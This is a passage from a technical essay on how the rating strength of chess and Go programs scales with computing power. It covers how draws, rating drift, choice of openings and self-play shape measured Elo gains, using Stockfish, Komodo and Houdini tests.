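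In 2000 the association lowered every rating on the list by 100 points because the top ratings were too high compared with those of people. If the weaker programs had been rated correctly, this made their ratings too low. Matches among computers may produce wider rating gaps than matches between computers and people. If so, the two scales can agree at only one level, and subtracting the same number from every rating can't correct the whole list.

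Computer rating lists allow a correction for drift that isn't possible with human lists, because a 1985 program on its original hardware plays as well today as it did then. Anyone who still has the machine can play the program against modern ones, or link it to them through a chain of programs in between, and fit all the ratings together.

### The hardware curve for chess

Thompson, Ge and Manso combined ratings from different sources over an even longer period, 1957 to 2019. For 31 of the chess programs they collected, they fitted a line relating rating to the logarithm of computing power, measured in positions examined per second. Ratings rose by 242 points (standard error 16) per tenfold increase in computing power, an exponent of about 0.6. The team that built Deep Blue had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, when planning the hardware needed to beat Garry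 Kasparov.

Until 2006, the ratings come from games between programs and people. By then programs had become too strong for people, so later ratings come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play one another. The programs with the most computing power are therefore mostly rated on a different scale from the others.

Thompson, Ge and Manso say that computing power rose by a factor of 10^8, or eight tenfold steps. If the programs were spread evenly over that range and those in the top two steps were rated 200 points too high, the fitted slope would be too steep by roughly 28 points per tenfold step. If they were rated 200 points too low, it would be too shallow by the same amount. The slope's standard error of 16 covers only the scatter of the programs around the line, not a mismatch between rating scales. A 200-point shift would also be hard to see on the graph, because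 individual ratings are typically about 180 points from the line.

Drift in human ratings would also change the slope, because computing power grew over the same years. It grew by 38 percent a year, or tenfold in about seven years, so one point of inflation a year would add about seven points to the slope. The alleged inflation of 150 points since the late 1970s would be about four points a year. If it had run through the whole period, it would account for about 30 of the slope's 242 points. Regan's evidence makes an error that large unlikely. The stretching at the bottom of FIDE's list is also unlikely to have affected the early programs' ratings, since FIDE didn't rate players below 2200 until 1993.

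The chess curve is therefore reasonable evidence that ratings rose by 200 to 300 points per tenfold increase in computing power, while programs and hardware were both improving. It is much weaker evidence that the line was straight, because a gradual bend of 100 points would be hard to distinguish from the scatter, and a bend around 2006 could come from the change of scale.

For Go, Thompson, Ge and Manso found almost the same slope, 246 points per tenfold increase, from 104 results. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they measured computing power for Go in arithmetic operations instead of positions and had few direct ratings. They inferred each program's amateur or professional rank from its opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones (extra stones the weaker side places before the game). They then converted the ranks to Elo points using a table from the European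 Go Federation.

The slope and shape of the Go line therefore depend on how many points that table gives to each rank. If the table put more points between the strong ranks, the same games would produce a line that bends upward. Games against people provide even less support for the top of the scale. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5135 is 1,335 points above human champion Shin Jinseo's 3800, which would mean about one human win in 2,200 games. Computing power explains only 49 percent of the variation in the Go ratings, and individual programs typically miss the line by about 400 points, so it would be hard to tell a straight line from a moderately curved one.

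## How draws shrink rating differences

Even in a single rating pool with no drift, the size of a rating gap depends on how often the players draw. A draw counts as half a point, so draws pull a match's score toward 50 percent.

Suppose program A wins two games for every one it loses to program B. If they never draw, A scores 66.7 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of 120 points. If they draw half their games, A wins a third of the games and loses a sixth. It then scores 58.3 percent, and the gap is 58 points.

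| Draws | A's wins | A's losses | A's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 120 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 58.3% | 58 |
| 75% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 54.2% | 29 |
| 95% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 50.8% | 6 |

In a close match, the rating gap is about 347 points times the difference between the share of games won and the share lost. Draws also limit how large the gap can get. If A and B draw 95 percent of their games and A wins the rest, A scores 52.5 percent and leads by only 17 points.

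All of these gaps predict the score correctly, but they can mislead when read as amounts of skill on a plot against log compute. If programs draw equally often at every level of compute, the gaps between closely rated programs all shrink by about the same factor, so a straight line stays straight but has a lower slope. If better programs draw more often, gaps near the top shrink more and the line bends down. For example, suppose there are five programs, and each has ten times the compute of the one below and wins two games for every loss against it. If the draw rate rose from step to step as in the table, the gaps would be 120, 58, 29 and 6 points.

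Draws also make slopes hard to compare between games. If a player with twice its opponent's compute always won two games for every one it lost, the scaling exponent would be 1 in a game without draws, such as Hex. It would be 0.49 in a game with 50 percent draws and 0.05 in one with 95 percent.

### Models with three results

The Elo formula doesn't give the probability of a draw. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model in two main ways to include it. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper assumed that a player has to outperform the opponent by some minimum margin to win, and that anything closer is a draw. If the players' strengths are a and b,

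P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(draw) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

θ sets the margin needed to win, and θ = 1 means no draws. When θ is 3, the margin is 191 Elo points and equal players draw half their games.

In 1970, Roger Davidson instead made the chance of a draw depend on the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(draw) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

In Davidson's model, equal players draw a fraction ν/(2 + ν) of their games. A's chance of winning divided by B's is a/b for any ν, so in a match between two players the estimated strength gap depends only on wins and losses.

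Here are the gaps that each method gives for the 2 to 1 example, with strengths converted to Elo points:

| Draws | Elo | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 58 | 80 | 120 |
| 75% | 29 | 68 | 120 |
| 95% | 6 | 62 | 120 |

Researchers can't tell from a match between two players which column is right, because each draw model has two adjustable numbers and fits the results exactly. With three or more players, they can check whether it is the ratio of wins to losses or the ratio of scores that multiplies along a chain, so that A's ratio against B times B's ratio against C equals A's ratio against C.

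The statistician Herbert David objected that in Davidson's model, draws don't bring two players' ratings closer together. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) illustrates the problem with two matches of 72 games. The stronger player wins 48 and loses 24 in the first match, and wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32 in the second. If draws count as half points, the score is 48 to 24 in both, but Davidson's model puts the players 120 rating points apart in the first match and 241 in the second. Edwards considers this undesirable because frequent draws suggest that two players are close in strength. He prefers to estimate strengths from the scores first, then estimate how often the players draw.

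Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, treats the same property as an advantage, since adding a third result doesn't distort the comparison of wins with losses. The disagreement is about whether a draw is evidence that the players are equal or just a game that didn't show which of them is stronger.

Elo implicitly assumes that equal players draw half their games. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) found that Elo's update rule matches Davidson's model with ν = 2, apart from a change of scale. Under this model, each game is like two small contests. A player who wins both wins the game, and a split is a draw. In English Premier League football, only about a quarter of games over ten seasons were draws, and Szczecinski and Djebbi's forecasts of wins, draws and losses with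 ν = 2 were particularly poor.

At other draw rates, Davidson's model produces expected scores that don't follow the logistic curve, so Elo gaps are no longer additive. Suppose equal programs draw 90 percent of their games, and each program on a ladder has twice the strength of the one below. Each step is about 12 Elo points, and ten steps add up to 122. But in a direct match between the top and bottom programs, draws are much less common, and the gap is 263 points. A chain of close matches could badly understate the distance between two programs. Draws can't explain the similar mismatch Jones found in Hex, because Hex has no draws.

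### Stronger players draw more often

Glickman examined 19,453 games played in international chess tournaments from 1995 to 2007 by players rated within 200 points of each other. For a given rating gap, draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, especially near the top of the rating range.

The models above can't reproduce this, because they give the same chance of a draw to any two pairs with the same rating gap. Glickman therefore changed the draw term in Davidson's model from ν√(ab) to

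ν(ab)^((1 + β)/2)

where a player rated 1500 has strength 1. If β is positive, draws become more common as both players get stronger. Glickman fitted a model of this kind, which also allows for White's advantage, to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. The estimate of β was 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.14. Letting the draw rate vary with strength improved the fit by 731 points on a measure where a difference of 3 already counts as support.

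Without White's advantage, the fitted model gives two players rated 1500 a 24 percent chance of a draw. For two players rated about 1850, Glickman reports 49 percent, but the formula with the fitted values gives 28 percent. If 28 percent is right, the rise in draws has little effect on rating differences among club players. A 2 to 1 ratio of wins to losses corresponds to a difference of 92 Elo points when the players average 1500, and 86 when they average 1850.

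The effect is much larger among chess programs. Stockfish's developers say that when top programs of similar strength start from balanced openings, their draw rate approaches 100 percent, especially in longer games on powerful hardware. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that draws become more common with longer thinking time on two large computer rating lists, CCRL and CEGT.

Test results published by Stockfish's developers show how draws can shrink a rating gap. They matched Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 from balanced openings, and the programs played each opening twice, swapping colors. With 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 17 led by 108 points. With six times as much time, it led by only 72.

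The developers recorded results for pairs of games, so we can calculate the highest possible draw rate. A pair that ends 1½ to ½ contains one draw, and a pair that ends 1 to 1 contains either two draws or a win for each side. At most 68 percent of the faster games and 79 percent of the slower ones were draws. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time as Stockfish 17 in the slower test, the rating gap fell to 7 points, and up to 96 percent of the games were draws. The true figure is probably close to 96 percent, because two such programs rarely win one game each from a balanced opening.

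### Comparing the margin with the noise

In *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, Schröder described a match of 10,000 games in which one program wins 100 and draws the rest. The winner is clearly better, but the Elo gap is only 3.5 points. Schröder felt it should be 200 or 300, but only about 10 if the program had won 1 game out of 100 and drawn the rest.

Another programmer, Álvaro Begué, replied that both matches have the same score, so they should have the same Elo gap. The longer match gives more certainty about who is better, but it doesn't show that the winner is better by a larger margin.

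Normalized Elo keeps the size of the advantage separate from the length of the match, but also takes account of how much results vary from game to game. It starts from the average margin over an even score, divided by the standard deviation of the score in a single game:

(average score − 0.5) / standard deviation

Schröder's match comes out equal to a match without draws that ends 55 to 45:

| | 100 wins, 9,900 draws, 0 losses | 55 wins, 0 draws, 45 losses |
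|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Margin over an even score | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of one game | 0.0497 | 0.497 |
| Margin in standard deviations | 0.1005 | 0.1005 |
| Elo gap | 3.5 | 35 |

The margin and the noise are both ten times smaller in Schröder's match. Stockfish's developers divide the margin by the noise, then multiply by about 347 so that the result agrees with ordinary Elo in close matches without draws. On that scale, the rating difference is 35 points in both matches.

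Normalized Elo measures how quickly a match reveals the better player. In either of these matches, about 400 games would typically give a lead of two standard errors. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. According to their *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, they set the limits for these tests in normalized Elo because the expected length of a test then doesn't depend on the draw rate or the openings.

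This makes normalized Elo a good tool for planning tests, but it isn't a better scale of skill. The program in Schröder's match gains only half a point over an even score in 100 games, while the other program gains five. Normalized Elo also shrinks with draws, though more slowly than ordinary Elo. In the 2 to 1 example, it falls from 123 points without draws to 84 with 50 percent draws and 26 with 95 percent. It also doesn't add up along a chain of programs. If draws never happen and each program scores 75 percent against the next, each step is about 200 normalized points, so two steps should add up to about 400. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 90 percent score over two steps, which corresponds to 463 points.

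A more drastic remedy is to leave draws out of the ratings. Kaufman says in *The shogi solution to draws in chess* that people have already tried this. He thought it might widen a gap of 6 Elo points between Stockfish and its rival Dragon to 60 or much more. Such ratings depend only on how often each player wins the games that aren't drawn, as Davidson's model does for two players. But they put the winner of Schröder's match infinitely far ahead, and would do the same if that program had won only one game and drawn the other 9,999.

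### Unbalanced openings and paired games

Testers can also reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions where one side already has an advantage. Stockfish's developers scale its evaluations so that the program wins half the time from a +1.00 position against an equal opponent, at about a minute per game. A position evaluated at 0.00 is almost certain to be drawn. A position near +1.00 is close to the border between a draw and a win, so a small difference in skill is more likely to change the result.

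To make this fair, the programs play each position twice, once from each side. Counting the two games together also removes noise. If an opening is so one-sided that White always wins, the games look like coin tosses when counted separately, but every pair ends 1 to 1. Fishtest therefore sorts pairs by their five possible scores, from 0 to 2, and its developers report that this saves a lot of testing time compared with counting wins, draws and losses game by game.

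From an unbalanced opening, the better program can often win with the favored side and draw with the other. In the slower test of Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, the newer program won 81 percent of game pairs from unbalanced openings by 1½ to ½, compared with 34 percent from balanced ones. The Elo gap was 164 points with unbalanced openings and 72 with balanced ones.

The developers also calculate a rating gap from the pairs alone:

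100 · log10((2 · pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 · pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½))

In the balanced test, Stockfish 17 won 1,196 pairs by 2 to 0 and 12,279 by 1½ to ½. It lost 131 by ½ to 1½ and none by 0 to 2. Counting each 2 to 0 win twice, the ratio of wins to losses is 14,671 to 131, or 112 to 1, which gives 100 × log₁₀(112) = 205 points. The factor of 100 is a convention, so these points can be compared only with others in the last column of the next table.

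| Base time per game | Openings | Elo gap | Game-pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 108 | 155 |
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 165 | 185 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 72 | 205 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 164 | 221 |

When the same two programs had more time, the gap between them shrank on one measure, stayed the same on another and grew on the third. The developers call the game-pair measure nearly independent of the openings. That is roughly true in the slower games, but in the faster ones the choice of openings changes the measure by about a fifth.

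This measure ignores level pairs, so it has the same weakness as leaving out draws. In the slower balanced test, it ignores 22,234 of the 35,840 pairs, and its value depends heavily on the 131 pairs that Stockfish 17 lost.

Unbalanced openings also limit the rating gap. If the better program wins every game from the good side and draws every game from the bad side, it scores 75 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. To get further ahead, it has to win games from the bad side. The gap of 164 points was already fairly close to that limit, which may be why it didn't grow with thinking time.

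A new release's improvement can also look small or large depending on the measure. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 gains up to 46 Elo points over version 17, which means a score of about 57 percent, and that it wins four times as many game pairs as it loses.

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, tests of the program against itself with different amounts of time have shown that unbalanced openings are "definitely better" for testing engines, meaning that they separate the two sides in fewer games. Michel Van den Bergh, the mathematician behind normalized Elo, warns in *Opening testing suites efficiency* that neither larger Elo gaps nor less noise is enough by itself to show that a test has improved. For example, if a gap doubles while the noise triples, the gap is harder to detect.

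Unbalanced openings may also test a different skill. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer in the same discussion as Schröder, imagined two players. One plays perfectly except that it blunders away a piece once every 10,000 moves. The other never blunders but gives up a hundredth of a pawn on every move. In 1,000 games from a balanced start, the steady player never gives up enough to lose, and it wins the 10 or so games in which the other blunders. From positions on the edge of a win, small errors can change the result, and the player that occasionally blunders wins the match by roughly 742 to 258.

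Kai Laskos, a physicist in the discussion, called the example implausible. In his data, strong and weak programs had similarly shaped error distributions, and their errors differed mainly in size, so the better program should win from both kinds of opening. Muller replied that results from drawn positions depend on the rarest and largest errors, on which Laskos had little data, and that a new program might have a different pattern of errors. Laskos is probably right about most pairs of existing programs. But Muller's example shows that the choice of openings can change which program rates higher, as well as the size of the gap.

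### Hidden improvement, or improvement that no longer matters

The Stockfish matches support the view that shrinkage hides real improvement. In the faster games from balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led by 108 points, and Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to match it. In the slower games, the lead was 72 points, but Stockfish 14 needed about sixteen times as much thinking time. The newer program's Elo lead fell by a third even though its advantage, measured in thinking time, grew.

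On the opposite view, a rating gap near zero can be correct, because Elo is supposed to predict results. Nobody has solved chess, but it is probably a draw with perfect play. If so, two programs that never make a losing mistake will always draw, even if one of them finds better moves, and the gap between their ratings should be near zero. Ratings in Connect Four leveled off in this way when programs caught up with the perfect solver. Starting from a lopsided position brings back wins and losses, but it also changes the game.

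Both views can be right about the same program. The small gap is the right number for predicting a match from the normal starting position, but it isn't enough on its own to tell whether extra compute still improves the program's moves.

Stockfish's developers ran a tournament among nine versions of the program that shows how much the choice of openings can affect the shape of a rating curve. The programs had 5 seconds per game plus a twentieth of a second per move. The table shows how many Elo points each new version gained over the previous one with each of three sets of openings. "Noob" and "8moves" are balanced sets.

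| New version | Unbalanced | Noob | 8moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 | 71 | 78 | 65 |
| Stockfish 14 | 77 | 75 | 67 |
| Stockfish 15 | 74 | 50 | 42 |

Progress looks steady with unbalanced openings but seems to slow sharply at Stockfish 15 with balanced ones, by more than the margins of error can explain. Draws are the most likely reason for the difference, but the way Stockfish is developed may also contribute. Its developers keep the changes that do well with their test openings, and they warn that this has repeatedly favored those openings in comparisons between versions. If they were already testing with unbalanced openings when they built Stockfish 15, that selection could explain part of its gain with those openings.

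## Chess programs given twice the thinking time

If Elo rises in a straight line with log compute, a chess program should get the same score against a copy with half its thinking time at every time setting. Chess programmers have run this test for decades, doubling the time for both copies after each match.

The two players are always fairly close in strength, so every match gives usable results, which very uneven matches often don't. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result puts no upper limit on the gap in strength.

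Doubling the thinking time leaves the program's knowledge unchanged, so these matches say little about extra training.

### Looking one ply deeper

Early testers mostly varied how far ahead a program looked, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). In 1982 Ken Thompson played his program Belle, then the computer world champion, against copies that looked one ply further. Between 3 and 8 plies, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign that the gain shrank at greater depths. If an extra ply takes about six times as long, the gain is roughly 95 points per doubling of time. A second Belle experiment in 1983 found a gain of 217 points per ply, with a hint of smaller gains from 6 plies on.

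Later experiments up to 1997 also found no clear bend. The program Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed over nine doublings, and The Turk's scores improved with depth beyond 6 plies. But Heinz concluded in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) that none of these experiments had enough games to measure the gains reliably. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. By Heinz's formula, an 80 percent score over 20 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, or around 100 Elo points, so a large decline in the gains could easily have gone unnoticed.

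Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. He calculated a range of plausible advantages for the deeper program in each match. No single value fell within all seven ranges at the 95 percent level, which indicated that the benefit of an extra ply wasn't constant. As depth increased, the deeper program won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found the evidence appeared stronger than Heinz had thought.

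A falling gain per ply doesn't necessarily mean a falling gain per doubling, because modern programs skip most possible moves and the time an extra ply takes changes with depth. Nominal depth can be a very poor guide to how much computation a search takes. In Rebel's *Experiments*, from the website of the chess program Rebel, the older program ProDeo scored 92 percent against Stockfish 8 when both searched to depth 4, but only 30 percent at depth 12.

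Rebel also played Stockfish 9 against copies searching one ply deeper. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results from the program's developers, records how many positions the same version examined at each depth in a search from the starting position. Combining the two gives a rough conversion from plies to doublings:

| Stockfish 9 | Depth 10 to 20 | Depth 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total Elo gain | 918 | 312 |
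| Increase in positions examined | 238 times | 31 times |
| Elo per ply | 92 | 31 |
| Elo per doubling | 116 | 63 |

The gain per ply fell by two-thirds, but the gain per doubling fell by a little under half. Part of the apparent bend came from later plies each taking fewer doublings. The conversion from plies to doublings is approximate, since it uses one search from one position and some of the deepest matches had only 100 games.

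### Doubling the time

The longest series is in Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. In 2013 he tested Houdini 3, one of the best programs of the time, doubling the number of positions it searched per move twelve times, from 2,000 to about 8 million. The first doubling added 303 Elo points and the last added 78.

In *Doubling of time control*, Strangmüller (2016) used clock time instead. He played copies of Komodo 9.3 against each other in matches of 3,000 games, with one copy given twice as long as the other. The times ranged from 10 seconds per game against 20 to about 21 minutes against 43, plus a small addition for each move. The gain from doubling the time fell from 144 Elo points in the shortest games to 51 in the longest.

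| Year | Program | Doublings | Games per step | Gain from first doubling | Gain from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Houdini 3 | 12 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 303 | 78 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.3 | 8 | 3,000 | 144 | 51 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 7 | 100 to 1,000 | 109 | 45 |

The gains from the first doubling aren't comparable across programs, because the tests started at different speeds. But within each series, the score from doubling the thinking time clearly falls with each further doubling, so the line of Elo against log thinking time flattens.

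Weaker programs can give a much straighter line. Rebel's *time odds matches* tested eleven programs in October 2021, with the slower copy taking 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds per move. Stockfish 14, the strongest, gained 38, 35, 15 and 24 points from the four doublings. Fruit 2.1, rated about 1,000 points lower, gained 121, 114, 124 and 112. The copy of Fruit with more time scored close to two-thirds of the points in each match, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 1. An older forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, reports a similar plateau of around 125 points per doubling for the program Gaviota.

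Stockfish's developers also measured the effect of small speedups, which helps them decide whether to keep a change to the code. Running 1 percent faster gained 2.10 points at 10 seconds per game and 1.43 at 60 seconds. A doubling equals about 70 successive speedups of 1 percent, so these rates correspond to 146 and 100 points per doubling if they hold that far. The developers recommend them only for speedups below about 5 percent and warn that the numbers depend on the hardware. The figures are also old, since *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) already reproduces them, and the version of the program is unspecified.

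Strangmüller's results started an argument about Elo. The programmer Dann Corbit called the falling gains evidence of "a fundamental flaw in the Elo model", arguing that a program obviously finds better moves with an hour than with a second. Sven Schüle replied that nothing in the results implied otherwise. Komodo's rating kept rising, by 766 points over the eight steps, and only the gains per step got smaller.

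Schüle reads the numbers correctly, although the total of 766 assumes that the gaps add up. Direct matches with larger differences in thinking time give mixed evidence on this. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained a total of 154 points over four separate doublings, but when one copy had sixteen times as much time as the other, it scored 74.4 percent, a gap of 185 points. Stockfish 9 gained a total of 286 points over three separate doublings, but only 253 in a direct match with eight times the time. Neither test had enough games to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

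### The rule of 70 points per doubling

Chess programmers have long used the rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed gains about 70 points. This figure is typical of the middle of these curves. Laskos estimated from his Houdini data that a doubling would gain about 70 points at 40 moves in 4 minutes, 55 at 40 moves in 40 minutes and 45 at 40 moves in two hours. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a contributor puts the gain for an average version of Komodo at 90 points from 3 to 6 seconds per move and 70 from 30 to 60.

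Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, says that the gain from doubling thinking time used to be about 70 points but is almost 0 for today's top programs. That may be nearly true of long games from balanced openings, where almost every game is a draw. But recent tests with Stockfish 14 still show gains of around 40 to 60 points from unbalanced openings.

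In the Houdini and Komodo results, each step doubles the thinking time, and the Elo gain per step falls. A steady gain of 70 points per doubling would also look like flattening on a graph with a linear time axis, but the choice of axis can't explain a fall in the gain per doubling.

Hippke's experiments show how much the estimated Elo gain per doubling of compute depends on the choice of rating list. Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute, or five doublings, to match Stockfish 13. The two versions are 631 Elo points apart in Stockfish's own tests, so each doubling would add 126 points. On the CCRL rating list, where many different programs play each other, they are 379 points apart, so each doubling would add 76.

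The factor of 32 doesn't depend on any rating scale, since it comes from finding the point where the two versions score equally. Hippke also estimated that the eightfold improvement in hardware between 2013 and 2021 was worth 189 points to Stockfish 3, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress in computer chess. The two ends of that range come from dividing 189 by 631 and by 379. His games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the factor could be different in longer games.

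### How much of the bend comes from draws

Draws became more common at almost every step of the Houdini and Komodo series, and frequent draws shrink Elo gaps. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the wins, draws and losses for Komodo, so the gains can be recalculated with the two draw models described earlier, Rao-Kupper and Davidson's. The last column shows the gains under Davidson's model, which here depend only on wins and losses.

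| Slower copy's time per game | Draws | Elo | Rao-Kupper | Wins and losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 49% | 144 | 224 | 355 |
| 20 seconds | 54% | 133 | 230 | 376 |
| 40 seconds | 58% | 112 | 201 | 333 |
| 80 seconds | 63% | 101 | 207 | 352 |
| 160 seconds | 65% | 93 | 200 | 344 |
| 320 seconds | 70% | 73 | 173 | 304 |
| 640 seconds | 73% | 59 | 143 | 253 |
| 1,280 seconds | 77% | 51 | 141 | 254 |

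Over the whole series, the gain per doubling falls by 65 percent in Elo, by 37 percent with Rao-Kupper, and by 28 percent when only wins and losses are counted. Roughly half of the decline therefore remains after allowing for draws.

Most of the bend that draws don't explain comes from the longer games. Up to 160 seconds, the Elo gain drops by about a third while the ratio of wins to losses barely changes, so draws can explain nearly all of the bend. Beyond 160 seconds the ratio drops too, by much more than chance would explain. If it had stayed at its first value of 7.7 wins per loss, the copy with more time would have lost 2.7 percent of games in the last match, but it lost 4.4 percent. Heinz's matches with Fritz show the same pattern, with a steady share of losses.

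Changing the scale removes less of the bend for Houdini. Its gain per doubling falls by 74 percent in Elo, 55 percent with Rao-Kupper and 41 percent with wins and losses alone. But the decline comes in a different place, with the ratio of wins to losses falling steadily over the first six doublings, when Houdini was examining very few positions, and then changing little. Laskos tried extending the ratio to longer games in two ways, letting it fall slowly in one and holding it constant in the other, and called the question "a bit of a mystery".

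Stockfish's more recent tests allow a check with unbalanced openings, which keep most games from ending in draws. The developers held Stockfish 17's time fixed and gave Stockfish 14 up to eight times as much. The table shows Stockfish 14's average gain per doubling across the three doublings. The last two rows use the developers' game-pair measure.

| Measure | Gain at 10 seconds per game | Gain at 60 seconds per game | Fall |
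|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 41 | 21 | 48% |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 61 | 39 | 36% |
| Game pairs, balanced openings | 64 | 52 | 19% |
| Game pairs, unbalanced openings | 67 | 57 | 15% |

Here too the bend gets much smaller but doesn't disappear. The game-pair measure probably gives the low end of the range for the real decline, as counting only wins and losses does for Komodo.

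### Programs close to perfect play

The bend could also come from programs approaching perfect play, as the leveling off in Connect Four did. Laskos fitted a curve to his Houdini gains and extended it to infinite thinking time. The gains added up to a finite total, which put a perfect player at about 4,870 on the CCRL list, 1,700 points above Houdini. He also offered a simpler rule for the gain from doubling:

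gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

where N is the number of positions the slower copy examines per move. For the first doubling it predicts 313 points, against the 303 he measured, and for the last it predicts 78, exactly as measured. But when another forum member added up the gains from this rule, the perfect player came out between 4,540 and 4,600, about 300 points lower. Two formulas that fit the same matches well can disagree badly about the limit.

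In 2020, Laskos withdrew his general claims about such limits in a later post in *Doubling of time control*. He wrote that the gain from doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating treats draws. A perfect player might rate below some imperfect programs because, although it would never lose, it might not set the traps that beat weaker opponents.

Stronger programs gain less Elo from a doubling than weaker ones, as they should if nearness to perfect play were the main cause of the bend. But the difference seems to come mainly from draws. From the first doubling in Rebel's tests, Fruit gained 121 points and Stockfish 14 gained 38, but Stockfish drew 84 percent of those games and Fruit 39 percent. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the gains are nearly equal, at 156 points for Fruit and 154 for Stockfish. Counting only wins and losses, Stockfish gained more than Fruit, 288 points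 to 225. Stockfish's figures are rough because it lost so few games.

Stockfish's developers found something similar when they gave each of seventeen versions of the program, from Stockfish 5 to 17.1, 20 percent more time than an identical copy. About half the games were draws for every version. The gain averaged 34 Elo points for versions 5 to 11 and 30 points for versions 12 to 17.1, although the newest versions are hundreds of points stronger than the oldest. In a separate tournament with very fast games, the gain from the same advantage fell further, from 38 points for Stockfish 7 to about 25 for Stockfish 15, both with unbalanced openings and with one of the sets of balanced openings. Stronger versions therefore seem to gain somewhat less from extra time, but the decline is much smaller than Elo gaps in drawish matches suggest.

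The gain from doubling a program's thinking time also depends on more than its strength. In Rebel's tests, Stockfish 11 gained more from every doubling than Koivisto 6.0, a program rated about 100 points lower. Stockfish 11 evaluates positions with rules that people wrote, while Koivisto uses a neural network. In 2007 Guid and Bratko used three programs to analyze more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that diminishing returns from deeper search depend on how well a program evaluates positions. A program that evaluates a position well before searching has less to gain from searching deeper.

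Nearly a quarter of the longest games had a winner, so neither copy of Komodo was close to avoiding all mistakes that lose games. This makes nearness to perfect play a weaker explanation for why Komodo's ratio of wins to losses fell in those games, but doesn't rule it out.

### Programs tuned for short games

Developers can't test thousands of small changes in long games, so they use games lasting seconds or minutes. They may therefore keep changes that help in short games and reject ones that would help only in long games. The gain from doubling thinking time would then fall as games got longer because developers hadn't optimized the program for long games. A program built for them might show a straighter line when Elo is plotted against log thinking time.

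The comparison between Stockfish 14 and 17 is evidence against a strong version of this. If three more years of testing had mostly improved play in short games, the newer version's advantage should have shrunk when both had more time. Instead, as noted earlier, it more than doubled when measured in thinking time. But the developers regularly test with both 10-second and 60-second games, so both matches stayed within the conditions they tune for. Comparing the two versions in hour-long games would be a better test.

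Programs differ in how well they use extra time. Rebel compared two rating lists from the testing group CEGT, one for games at 40 moves in 4 minutes and one at 40 moves in 20 minutes. On the slower list, Houdini 6 was rated 17 points lower, Stockfish 9 was 5 points higher, and Alfil 15.4 was 122 points higher. Ratings from lists with different time limits aren't exactly comparable, but a shift common to all programs can't explain why some rose and others fell.

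### Copies with the same blind spots

Two copies of a program evaluate positions in the same way. This could exaggerate the value of extra time, because the copy with more time examines most of the same lines as its opponent and then searches deeper. It could also hide some of that value, because neither copy will exploit a kind of position that both misjudge. Hippke argues that self-testing inflates ratings, citing a gap of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and 13 in the program's own tests, compared with 379 on the CCRL list. The two sources also use different playing conditions, so the shared evaluation may not explain all of the difference.

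But shared blind spots could cause the bend only if their effect changed with thinking time. Games against other opponents can test this. The gain from extra time still fell when Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17, a different version but a close relative. It also fell for the small AlphaZero-style chess program described earlier, whose ratings came from games against Stockfish 13.

Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, reports a straighter line. Alsakka combined a small neural network with a tree search and rated it against Stockfish set to several reduced strengths. The four doublings from 800 to 12,800 simulated continuations per move added 46, 59, 64 and 64 points. Alsakka calls this a steady gain with no sign of saturation. But the individual ratings have margins of error of 76 to 115 points, so the gain per doubling could have fallen by half without being detected.

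Alsakka had already been misled once by results against the same set of opponents. In those results, a simplified search seemed to play as well as the ordinary one while running almost five times faster, but in thousands of direct games it was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations. A long series of direct matches against varied opponents, with the same ratio of thinking times at every level, would distinguish shared blind spots from a real decline much better than games between copies or a noisy ladder can.

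## Measuring skill without ratings

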